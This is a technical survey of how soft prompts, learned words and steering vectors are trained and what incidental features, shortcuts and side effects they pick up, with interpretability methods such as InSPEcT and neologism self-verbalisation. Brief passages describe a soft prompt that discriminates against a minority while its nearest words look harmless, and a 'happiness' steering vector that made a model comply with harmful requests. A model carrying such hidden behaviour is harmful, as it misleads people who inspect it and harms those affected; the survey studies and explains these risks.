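# What learned soft prompts and steering vectors encode beyond their intended concept

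## How soft prompts and steering vectors are learned from examples

Soft prompts, learned words and steering vectors are small sets of numbers that change what a trained AI model produces. Someone who wants politer answers, or pictures of their own cat, collects examples, derives the numbers from them and feeds those numbers into the model as it runs. The model stays *frozen*, meaning that its weights, the millions or billions of numbers produced by its original training, do not change. The methods therefore take little computation and are easy to undo, and one copy of a model can serve many purposes.

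People name soft prompts and steering vectors after the concept they want them to encode, called the *intended concept*. For example, they call a vector made by comparing polite answers with rude ones "the politeness vector". But the vector is computed from the examples, so if the polite answers are also longer or all open with the same phrase, the vector can encode that difference too. An *incidental feature* is anything besides the intended concept that the examples or the training procedure add to a soft prompt or steering vector.

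### Tokens, embeddings, layers and activations

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. For example, "cat" might be token 1777 (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The model uses a table to replace each token's number with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the token at the input. The embeddings then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens in the text and outputs a new list for every token. These lists are called *activations*. The word "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence, but its activations in later layers can reflect whether the sentence is about rivers or money. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds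 it to the text, and repeats the process.

Llama 2 7B Chat, a model often used in steering research, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers. In a model like this, researchers insert soft prompts and learned words among the input embeddings and add steering vectors to the activations in later layers.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is one or more embeddings that a training procedure adjusts until the frozen model does some task well. These embeddings correspond to no real word, unlike those of an ordinary prompt, which all come from the model's embedding table. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) trained a forerunner, a prefix of "virtual tokens" that acts at every layer. A few months later, in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) simplified this by training only embeddings at the input.

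Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. The examples are N pairs of a review x and the right label y. The soft prompt P sits in front of the embedded review, and training looks for the P that minimises the average loss:

P* = argmin over P of (1/N) Σ −log p(yᵢ | [P; xᵢ])

Here p(yᵢ | [P; xᵢ]) is the probability that the frozen model assigns to the right label when its input is the soft prompt followed by the review. The loss is small when that probability is close to one. Each step of gradient descent slightly changes the numbers in P to lower the loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Lester and colleagues ran 30,000 steps. For their largest model, with 11 billion weights, a five-token soft prompt has 20,480 numbers.

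The formula does not mention sentiment. A soft prompt could lower the loss a good deal just by making the model reply with one of the two label words, regardless of the review, since without it the model might reply with a whole sentence. Using anything that predicts the label in the training examples would lower the loss further. This includes the review's sentiment, and also its length if the positive reviews happen to be shorter.

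Lester and colleagues describe three starting points for training a soft prompt: random numbers, the embeddings of common words, and the embeddings of the answer labels. They include the labels because starting from them should prime the model to restrict its output to valid answers. A soft prompt that starts from the labels therefore carries some information about the answer format before training begins.

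### Learned words

A learned word is a single new vocabulary item with a trained embedding. The arithmetic is much the same as for a soft prompt, but a soft prompt goes in front of every input, while the user can put a learned word anywhere in an ordinary sentence. Researchers call it a pseudo-word in work on images and a neologism in work on text.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, introduced the technique for image generators under the name textual inversion. Their starting material is three to five pictures of, say, one particular cat. The generator makes images by removing noise step by step, so the training procedure adds noise to one of the pictures, supplies the caption "A photo of S*", and measures how badly the generator predicts the noise:

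v* = argmin over v of E ‖ε − ε̂(z, t, caption with v)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε̂ is the frozen generator's prediction of it, z is the noisy picture in the generator's internal encoding, t is the noise level, and E is the average over pictures, captions, noise and noise levels. Training changes only v, the embedding of the made-up word S*, which usually starts as the embedding of a rough description such as "cat" or "sculpture".

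Gal and colleagues want the embedding to capture fine visual detail, and they expect this objective to achieve that. The objective also favors encoding the background. If every photograph shows the cat on the same sofa, an embedding that encodes the sofa reconstructs the photographs better than one that leaves it out. Gal and colleagues therefore use pictures that vary the background or the pose.

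Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, applied the idea to text and called it neologism learning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the method further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. Each training prompt is an ordinary question plus a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. It is paired with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected response that represents the model's default behaviour. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the rejected one. The new word's embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated real word, which was "accurate" for concepts of length and "single" for flattery or refusal. When a prompt omits the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

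In this scheme, a strong language model writes the chosen responses under instructions to show the concept, and the rejected responses represent the smaller frozen model's default behavior. Each pair therefore differs in authorship as well as in the concept, so training can also lower the loss by learning any habit of phrasing that distinguishes the stronger model from the frozen one.

### Steering vectors

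A steering vector is a direction that the user adds to the model's activations, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. The usual recipe needs no gradient descent. The maker collects *contrastive examples*, texts that show the concept on one side and texts that do not on the other, runs them all through the frozen model, records the activations at one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

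v = (mean activation on positive examples) − (mean activation on negative examples)

While the model generates text, each activation h at that layer becomes

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. Current work still uses this pair of formulas, for instance Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*.

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used the term "steering vector" for a vector that gradient descent finds for a single sentence and that makes a frozen model reproduce that sentence. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead computed the vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Two such prompts differ in many ways besides sentiment, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and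 colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, A or B. They take the activations at that letter and later add the averaged vector at every position after the user's prompt.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that the mean difference between positive and negative activations is the fixed shift that brings negative activations closest to positive ones, in mean squared distance. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations of a positive and a negative example, and v is the shift added to h₋, the derivative of that distance with respect to v is 2v − 2E(h₊ − h₋), which is zero exactly when v is the mean difference. But this shift is optimized to match the whole positive activation,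 including whatever in it is unrelated to the intended concept.

### Politeness and length

Suppose an activation held just two numbers, one for politeness and one for length. Someone making a steering vector writes pairs of answers, one polite and one blunt. In every pair, the politeness number is one unit higher for the polite answer.

If the polite answer is also one unit longer in every pair, the mean difference is v = (1, 1). Steering with this vector adds as much length as politeness. Changing α does not alter this ratio, because it scales both numbers by the same factor.

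Now suppose the polite answer is one unit longer in three of four pairs and one unit shorter in the fourth. The length component is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4, so v = (1, 0.5). The vector still contains length, at half the size of the politeness component, even though one pair pointed the other way.

Finally, suppose length is unrelated to politeness, and a coin toss decides whether the polite answer in each pair is one unit longer or one unit shorter. The length part is zero on average, but a particular set of n pairs will rarely balance exactly. Each pair contributes +1 or −1, with a variance of 1, so the mean of n independent pairs has a variance of 1/n and a typical size of 1/√n. Halving this accidental part therefore takes four times as many pairs. Its typical size is 0.5 with four pairs and 0.1 with a hundred.

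With four pairs, a three-to-one split in either direction occurs by chance in half of all sets. Someone who gets v = (1, 0.5) from four pairs therefore cannot tell whether polite answers generally tend to be longer or whether the split was due to chance. With a hundred pairs, chance is a much less likely explanation, because a length component of 0.5 would be five times the typical chance deviation.

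Adding more examples corrects only imbalances that arise by chance. If polite answers are longer three times out of four in the source data, a hundred pairs will give the vector an answer-length component near 0.5, and ten thousand pairs will give one even closer to 0.5. The average converges to the true mean difference between the two sides, which here includes length.

The square-root rule carries over to real activations. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the maker keeps the concept examples fixed and draws N random examples to compare them with, the total variance of the difference of means falls as 1/N. The total matters because real activations have thousands of numbers instead of two, and small errors add up. If each of 4,096 numbers had an independent error of 0.1, the combined error would be 6.4 units long, compared with 1 for the politeness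 part. This figure is only an illustration, since real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but it is a reason to prefer hundreds of pairs to a handful.

Correcting a systematic imbalance requires different examples. In the toy case, the maker could rewrite half the pairs so that the polite answer is the shorter one. Similarly, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) randomises whether A or B marks the positive answer in multiple-choice questions, so that the vector does not simply become "A minus B". Wang and colleagues, whose prompts are lists of clue words, discard any pair whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens. *AmbiSteer* (2026) presents a method for getting image-reading models to handle ambiguous questions. The method starts from free-form answers, which the paper acknowledges may differ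 a lot in length and wording. The paper also tries the format where only the answer letter changes.

Balancing only works for features the maker thinks of. Wang and colleagues list several features that commonly differ between the two sides, including syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. Sometimes the task itself ties a feature to the contrast. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers models that succeed on a type of question almost exactly when they output one particular label. Comparing their successes with their failures then amounts to comparing one label with the other, and averaging over more cases doesn't help. Some features are also hard to separate in principle. Being polite takes extra words, so a polite answer of the same length as a blunt one has to leave something else out.

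Soft prompts and learned words are not computed by subtraction, but they can also pick up both regularities in the source of the examples and coincidences in the sample. Encoding a regularity that runs throughout the source lowers the average loss on a sample of any size, whereas a coincidence in twenty examples mostly disappears in two thousand. Because these vectors are trained by gradient descent, they also depend on their starting point, and adding examples is not guaranteed to remove that dependence. Different vectors can provably produce the same behaviour, so the vector that training produced cannot be inferred from success at the task.

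### Three causes of an unwanted change

A *side effect* is a change in any behaviour other than the one the user meant to steer, whatever its cause. For example, steering for politeness might also make answers longer. This could happen for at least three different reasons.

**The vector contains an incidental feature.** When v = (1, 1), the vector has picked up length from the examples, so steering with it also makes the answers longer. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi et al., 2026) argues that mean-difference vectors tend to mix several content and style concepts in this way. Better examples would help, as would removing the length component from the vector.

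**The model links the two behaviours.** Here the vector changes only politeness, v = (1, 0), but the layers above it make more polite answers longer. Suppose the length of the final answer equals the length number plus half the politeness number. One unit of steering then makes the answer half a unit longer, just as the vector (1, 0.5) would in a model without the link. We cannot distinguish the two cases by measuring the answers.

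Such links can appear without any vector. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) notes that prompting a model to be outgoing or engaging also makes its answers longer. Braun describes the geometric version, in which two features have directions that are not at right angles, so moving an activation along one also moves it along the other. Some of these links may come from the features themselves, as with toxicity and negative sentiment, because toxic text is usually negative.

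Rebalancing the examples does not remove a link inside the model between the concept and another property. When such a link exists, steering with a vector that contains only the concept also changes the other property. In the toy model, the user would have to steer with (1, −0.5), which includes some shortness, to increase politeness without changing length.

The distinction affects how much one can infer from a side effect. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a "happiness" vector that made a model comply with harmful requests, and interpret such cases as evidence that a single direction often contains several concepts. They may be right, but the observation is equally consistent with a vector that encodes only happiness in a model that links happiness with compliance.

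**The steering is too strong.** The layers above the point of intervention learned to process the kind of activations that ordinary text produces, and h + αv can fall outside that range. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) describes how the steered activation can drift in length or direction as α grows or as the additions accumulate from token to token, making the text repetitive and less fluent. The usable range of α may also be narrow. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the added vector often has to be at least about as long as the activation itself. Panickssery and colleagues limited their range of multipliers because larger ones degraded the text.

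Soft prompts and learned words have no α to increase, but training can still move their embeddings far from those of real words. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that their new embeddings could grow unusually long, and they tried a penalty that keeps the length near 1.

Degraded text can be mistaken for an ordinary side effect. If an answer repeats its last sentence six times, for example, a word count will show only that it is longer. Checking whether the side effect grows with α does not identify the cause, because side effects from an incidental feature or a link inside the model also grow with α. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that, in general, methods with an adjustable strength cause more side effects as they steer harder. Turning the strength down is more informative. In the toy model, extra length from an incidental feature or an internal link shrinks in proportion to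 the politeness, while damage from excessive strength should mostly disappear below some level at which the politeness is still present. Real models are not that linear, so the comparison is rough. A second check is a *random-direction control*, in which the user adds random vectors of the same magnitude as the steering vector. If those degrade the text just as badly, the damage probably comes from the vector's magnitude.

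## Soft prompts for text classification: misleading nearest words and learned shortcuts

A soft prompt is a list of embeddings, and the words in the model's vocabulary have embeddings too, so the obvious way to read a soft prompt is to look up the words closest to each of its vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

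In 2021, Lester and colleagues looked up the words nearest to each vector in their own soft prompts. The five nearest words were often closely related, such as "Technology", "technology" and "Technologies", which did not happen with random vectors. Vectors that started as the embedding of an answer label often still had that label among their nearest words after training. Labels also appeared near vectors in prompts that had started from random numbers or common words. In prompts trained on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages, "science", "technology" and "engineering" were among the frequent neighbours, and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggested that training puts the possible answers into the prompt, and perhaps a subject area too. However, the nearest words made little sense when read in order.

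### What the nearest word misses

The word nearest to a trained soft prompt vector can simply be the word it started from. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, looked up the nearest words of soft prompts for six models, where each vector had started as the embedding of a randomly chosen vocabulary word. In every model, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting word, although in five of the six models they had moved far from it, to a median cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.34.

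That is possible because embeddings have so many dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the best match among 100,000 random directions would only reach about 0.07. A vector can turn more than 70 degrees away from its starting word and still be closer to it than to anything else. (Real embeddings are not spread out evenly like random directions, so these figures are only a guide.)

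In the sixth model, a version of GPT-OSS with 20 billion weights, the vectors barely changed direction during training, with a cosine of 0.999. Zhang and colleagues had trained this prompt to make the model do mathematics like a sibling model that had gone through extra training. The starting vectors closed 2% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities and the trained vectors closed 86.8%, although the nearest words stayed almost entirely the same.

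The words nearest to a soft prompt can still hint at what it learned. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) print the nearest words of several 100-vector prompts for BoolQ, trained on the model T5-small. Most are Romanian words with no visible connection to the task, but "yes" appears repeatedly. The best prompt reached 62% accuracy, against 38% for the model without a prompt. About 62% of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so always answering "yes" would score about 62%, and always answering "no" about 38%. The soft prompt may therefore have done little more than switch the model from always answering "no" to always answering "yes". Patel and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the word list alone could not establish it, but the repeated "yes" would have been a good reason to check the model's answers.

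### Prompt waywardness

How far apart can the nearest words and the task be? Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, picked the words first. They then trained a soft prompt to do an unrelated task while staying close to those words, by adding a distance term to the usual loss:

ℓ′(P) = ℓ(P) + γ · (1/L) ‖P − E(t)‖²

Here ℓ(P) is the ordinary task loss of the soft prompt P, t is the chosen text, E(t) is the list of its embeddings, and L is the number of tokens in t. The weight γ sets how strongly training holds the prompt near the text. Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, while a prompt trained with a very large γ hardly moves from the text and does the task badly. Khashabi and colleagues used γ = 0.01 for their main results.

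They chose 62 irrelevant texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. The frozen model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. For each text and each of five classification datasets, they trained one prompt with the distance term and one of the same length without it, both starting from the text's embeddings. The table gives averages over all the texts and three random seeds.

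| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without distance term | Accuracy with distance term | Relative loss | Word overlap with the irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews, 2 grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | film reviews, 5 grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | news articles, 4 topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
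| TREC | questions, 6 types of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On the first four datasets, the nearest words matched at least 94% of the irrelevant text, and the relative loss of accuracy averaged a little over 1%. TREC was the exception on both measures, possibly because good prompts for it are hard to learn. One SST-5 prompt, whose nearest words were a line of C++ code, graded film reviews with 50.5% accuracy, about the same as the average prompt trained without the distance term.

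Khashabi and colleagues also tried texts that correctly describe the task, five for each dataset. The average loss in accuracy was 1.6%, about the same as with irrelevant texts, so accurate nearest words gave no advantage. Larger models lost less accuracy. On SST-2, the loss fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Matching a prompt to a chosen text failed only when the prompt was very short. With four tokens, the overlap between the prompt's nearest words and the text fell below 60%.

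Their explanation is that each word is the nearest neighbour of a whole region of embedding space, so infinitely many vectors map to the same word. The prompt also enters below the first layer, and the many layers above it can turn small differences between those vectors into large differences in output.

The experiment shows that nearest words do not determine what a soft prompt does, so people who accept a prompt from someone else cannot rely on those words to check it. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but its nearest words form a harmless description of the task.

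These experiments do not show that nearest words are always arbitrary, because ordinary training includes no term that pulls a prompt towards a chosen text, such as a line of code. Even with that term, the task sometimes affected the nearest words. In the few SST-5 examples that Khashabi and colleagues print, the word that differs from the chosen text is usually "terrible", the label of the lowest grade. For instance, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep". The experiments also do not rule out other ways of reading a soft prompt. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that soft prompts lie in regions of embedding space distinct from those of natural language, which is a reason to doubt any method that compares them directly with words.

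### InSPEcT: letting the model describe the prompt

In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) had the frozen model process the soft prompt and then put the result into words. Their method, InSPEcT, has four steps.

1. Run the soft prompt through the model and record the activations at its n positions in one chosen layer.
2. Write a second input: a few descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", followed by n placeholders (x x x).
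3. Run the second input, and in a chosen layer overwrite the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. After a list of task descriptions, the natural continuation is another task description, and the copied activations should supply its content.

A nearest-word lookup handles each vector separately, while InSPEcT copies all the positions together after they have passed through model layers that can combine them.

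Ramati and colleagues trained twelve soft prompts per task, with 7 to 56 vectors, on Llama 2 7B Chat and again on Llama 3 8B Instruct. One description generated from a prompt trained on SST-2 was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". They scored the descriptions by the share of class labels they contained and by their word overlap with correct task descriptions. Both scores tended to rise with the soft prompt's accuracy and length. They left out TREC because their prompts for it performed badly and gave poor descriptions.

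The example tasks in the second input might supply the content. In the version published in 2025, Ramati and colleagues replaced them with an empty input and with a nonsensical one. The correct labels still appeared, though the format varied a lot.

The outputs are rougher than the best examples suggest. The list of accurate descriptions in the 2024 version includes "ES of negativity, but positivity?" and "anarchy Is this a good or bad thing?". Many outputs roughly match the labels but convey little else about the task, as one would expect if the prompts had mainly learned the permitted answers.

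A label's absence from a description is weaker evidence about the prompt than its presence. For SST-5, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", but the same prompts could still make the model answer "terrible". It gave that answer for 43.1% of the reviews labelled "terrible", and answered "bad", the neighbouring label, for 50.1%. This is some evidence against Ramati and colleagues' suggestion that the prompts' accuracy may be low partly because they don't cover the full range of grades.

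### Shortcuts learned from SNLI

The experiment most directly relevant to incidental features uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). SNLI has known shortcuts. For example, negations and vague words occur more often with some classes than with others, so a model can often guess the class from a single word without comparing the sentences.

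Ramati and colleagues trained ten soft prompts on SNLI, each with 14 tokens and a different random start, and saved them at intervals over eight epochs (passes through the training data). They then changed the second input of InSPEcT. Instead of listing example tasks, it asked what features serve to classify each label in "the following task", with the placeholders at the end. In the outputs they counted three groups of words:

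- shortcut words, meaning the five words most strongly tied to each class according to earlier research on SNLI;
- the ten most common words across all the outputs;
- ten random words from the outputs.

They compared each count with the count for the same prompt before training. The shortcut words became more frequent early in training, while the other two groups became less frequent.

This alone does not show that the prompts use the shortcuts. A word like "outside" could appear in a description just because it is common in SNLI. The two comparison groups do not rule that out, because Ramati and colleagues drew them from the model's outputs rather than the dataset. Equally common SNLI words with no tie to any class would have made a better comparison.

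So they also looked at the predictions. For a shortcut word w and its associated class c, they took all the examples that contain w and computed

bias = (% that the model assigns to c) − (% that truly belong to c)

Their example is "outside", which is associated with entailment. If 65% of the examples containing "outside" are true cases of entailment and the model predicts entailment for 70%, the bias is 5 percentage points. The bias was generally positive when the description contained shortcut words and centred around zero when it did not. They compared the two groups with a sign test, which counts how often a difference goes one way and calculates how likely a fair coin would be to do the same, and got a p-value of 2.96 × 10⁻¹¹.

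That is decent evidence of a correlation, though the p-value probably overstates its strength. A sign test assumes independent observations, and many of these come from successive versions of the same ten prompts.

The bias measure has a weakness too. A soft prompt that makes the model predict entailment 5 points too often on every kind of example would score about 5 for "outside" even if the word had no influence. Training could also bring SNLI vocabulary into the descriptions and, for unrelated reasons, make the predictions more lopsided.

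Ramati and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They propose editing a description, converting it back into a soft prompt, and checking whether performance changes. A simpler experiment would be to remove SNLI examples until "outside" no longer predicts entailment, then retrain the prompts. If the original prompts had learned that shortcut, "outside" should become less prominent in the new descriptions, and the bias toward entailment should weaken.

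InSPEcT has two further limits as a check. Ramati and colleagues tested it only on classification, where there is a short list of answers to look for. In the SNLI experiment, they also knew in advance which words to count. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut would have to spot it in outputs like the ones quoted above.

### Training a translator

InSPEcT also depends heavily on which two layers the user chooses. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) tried all 1,024 combinations on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that most gave nonsense. They picked the best pair by comparing the outputs with the correct task description, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar soft prompt does not have. When they chose one pair on a set of training tasks and applied it to new classification prompts, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels. For a prompt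 that sorted sentences by musical instrument, the output described one of InSPEcT's own example tasks, identifying an author as "Shakespeare or Marlowe".

Their alternative is a model that translates soft prompts into text. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same Llama model to take the vectors of a soft prompt as input and produce a description of its task. This requires many soft prompts, each trained on its own dataset, so for classification they generated 5,500 small datasets with five related labels each, such as "music, films, books, art, software". They trained a second, general translator on 539 tasks of many kinds, with human-written instructions as the desired output.

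On new classification prompts, the first translator recovered 80% of the labels on average. Kongsomjit and colleagues then tested the general translator by using its descriptions as text prompts in place of the soft prompts, much like the plug-in test for learned words. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how much their word sequences overlapped with the correct answers. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and the descriptions 0.22, or roughly 32% of the soft prompts' performance. Descriptions from InSPEcT kept 13%.

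In a separate check, the human-written instructions scored only about 0.24, so most of the gap seems to lie between the soft prompt and any plain description of the task, rather than between a good translation and a bad one. The 32% therefore probably does not measure how much of the soft prompt's content the translator recovered. Part of the gap may come from answer format, since a model following a written instruction may add a sentence of explanation and score lower on overlap even when its answer is right. Kongsomjit and colleagues do not separate this effect from the rest of the gap.

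Zhang and colleagues found a wider gap with their mathematics prompt. It made the model more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus", which looks like a habit of checking intermediate results. Yet a written instruction to question and check each result closed only 2.1% of the difference between the two models, while the soft prompt closed 86.8%. They conclude that a soft prompt does not learn a message that can be put into words. This goes further than their evidence, because they tried only three hand-written instructions, one of which was a neutral control. The evidence does show that a plausible summary of a soft prompt can be a very poor substitute for it.

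Translations can also be fluent but wrong. The general translator turned an SST-5 prompt into instructions for deciding whether a sentence is an invitation to join a community. For Subj, it got both labels right but wrongly added that the texts were Amazon reviews of food products. Such errors are harder to spot than nonsense, because a reader cannot tell from the text alone that the Amazon reviews are invented.

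A more basic problem for finding shortcuts is that the translator learned from descriptions of *what* each task is. Kongsomjit and colleagues note that it therefore does not describe *how* a soft prompt solves the task. If an SNLI prompt relied heavily on the word "outside", the translator would at best produce a correct description of SNLI. InSPEcT is cruder but more useful here, because its user can at least ask about features.

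A soft prompt can also perform poorly even when its description is accurate. One prompt for classifying sentences as pity, empathy, compassion, mercy or sorrow was only 41% accurate, yet the classification translator recovered all five labels. Kongsomjit and colleagues suspect that such prompts contain the right task but the small model fails to carry it out. Researchers working on image models have also started to verbalise soft prompts, as in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026).

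### Does readability cost accuracy?

Another option is to make the prompt readable from the start. Patel and colleagues distinguish two requirements. A prompt is *faithful* if its nearest words reflect what the vectors do, for instance by producing similar outputs when used as a text prompt. Prompt waywardness is a failure of faithfulness. A prompt is *scrutable* if a person can understand its nearest words, a requirement that a list of Romanian nouns does not meet.

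To make faithfulness automatic, the researchers used a method that searches for prompts made of real words. They then added a reward for low perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, in the hope that more predictable prompts would be more readable. On SST-2, accuracy with five-word prompts fell from 81% to 71%. The prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which is hardly more readable. Longer prompts began to repeat words like "Site" and "Manager", since repetition is easy to predict.

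Patel and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance, but their results support only the narrower claim that penalizing perplexity lowers accuracy in small models from the GPT-2 era. Because the prompts never became readable, the experiment cannot show how readability itself would affect performance, and Patel and colleagues concede that perplexity may be a poor proxy for readability. *Concept Based Continuous Prompts for Interpretable Text Classification* (2024) reports that soft prompts broken down into readable concepts reach accuracy comparable to that of ordinary soft prompts.

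*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a promising change to the training. The soft prompt is trained inside short phrases such as "Be ___." and "You should ___.", which give it a grammatical role, instead of in front of the input. The goal was to reproduce the effect of the instruction "Be concise." on Gemma 3 4B. An ordinary soft prompt closed 97% of the gap in the model's output probabilities, but when asked what the prompt meant, the model gave answers like "Rewrite." The version trained inside phrases closed 99%, and the model described it as "Be concise."

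When the model described the ordinary version of a soft prompt for answering in Spanish, all its descriptions were in Spanish, because the prompt also affected the language of the description. When the prompt was instead trained inside phrases, the model described it in English: "Please respond in Spanish."

Both of those targets were originally short instructions, so a short description of each had to exist. The post also covers a behaviour with no obvious wording, a brooding literary style produced by a steering vector. For this style, the ordinary soft prompt closed 76% of the gap, while the version trained inside phrases closed only 66%. The model's descriptions of the version trained inside phrases ranged from "Emulate J.G. Ballard." to the names of characters that do not exist.

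## New words learned from a few texts or images

Users can also put learned words in sentences to combine them with other words, negate them, or ask the model what they mean. Hewitt and colleagues call asking the model for a learned word's meaning *self-verbalisation*. Like InSPEcT, it uses the frozen model to describe a trained vector, but the user only has to type a question such as "What are some synonyms for ___?"

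The model never saw questions about the new word in training, and it may make up an answer. Hewitt and colleagues therefore check each verbalisation with a *plug-in test*, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the verbalisation and measures whether the model's behaviour stays the same.

### Seven words for Gemma

They froze Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained one new word embedding for each of seven concepts. For each word, they used 700 questions from LIMA, a varied collection. A stronger model wrote three answers to each question, following instructions such as "Be as concise as possible," which gave 2,100 training examples per word.

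They then tested each word on 100 other questions and computed how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's default behaviour and the training answers:

gap closed = (score with the word − default score) / (training score − default score)

For example, Gemma's default answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers for the one-sentence word averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, which closed 98% of the gap (41.0 of 41.7 sentences). The plug-in test uses the same formula to score a verbalisation.

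| Concept | Starting word | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Some synonyms from Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | −1% | detailed, extensive, lengthy |
| short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | 36% | exact, precise, accurate |
| one sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | 86% | statement, declaration, record |
| frequent use of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | 2% | solitary, lone, single |
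| flattery | single | 103% | 100% | 17% | unmatched, unrivaled, unique |
| refusal | single | 95% | 76% | 23% | ineffective, unproductive, nonfunctional |
| wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | 13% | small, tiny, little |
| average | | 92% | 83% | 25% | |

Six of the seven words brought Gemma's answers close to the training answers or slightly past them. The word for long answers raised the average length only from 778 words to 1,046, while the training answers averaged 1,512.

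The words also seem to depend partly on the one sentence used in training. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced "Give me a ___ answer" with another phrasing, such as "Answer in a ___ manner", the average for five of the words fell from 101% to 75%. Versions trained on sixteen phrasings, six of them negated, scored 96% on the new phrasings, though they also trained for about ten times as many steps, which may explain part of the improvement.

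### What a successful plug-in test shows

To produce the long descriptions, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word, such as what "___ responses" are like. They wrote the first few words of each reply themselves so that Gemma would answer the question as asked. They also asked Gemma nearly the same questions without the new word. A larger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed both sets of replies into one instruction for the plug-in test.

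A high score shows that the instruction is enough to produce the behaviour being scored, but the instruction and the learned word may still do different things. For example, the word for wrong answers was trained on responses to a request for something "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect", while the instruction tells Gemma to reply often with a random word or string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. Nonsense is a wrong answer to almost any question, so the AI judge gave these replies 9.3 out of 10 for wrongness, compared with 7.8 for the learned word and 7.6 for the training answers, which is why the instruction scored 127%. A second measurement, such as the length or fluency of the answers, would probably have revealed the difference.

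The long descriptions also draw on how Gemma replied, as well as what it said about the word. Each question in the questionnaire included the usual "Give me a ___ answer", so Gemma often displayed the behaviour while replying. For example, it flattered the questioner when asked about the word for flattery. A reader could describe some of these words from the style of the replies, even if everything Gemma stated about them were false. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with the word for frequent use of "like", because Gemini may have relied on how often "like" appeared in the replies. Single synonyms leave less room for this, and they scored much lower, averaging 25% for the first synonym and 39% for the best one.

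### The "lack" case

The plug-in test came from an informal experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues trained an earlier version of the one-sentence word and prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. The output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the list included "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

Adding "Give me a lack answer" to the prompt cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, meaning a word that seems to people unrelated to the new word but has a similar effect on the model.

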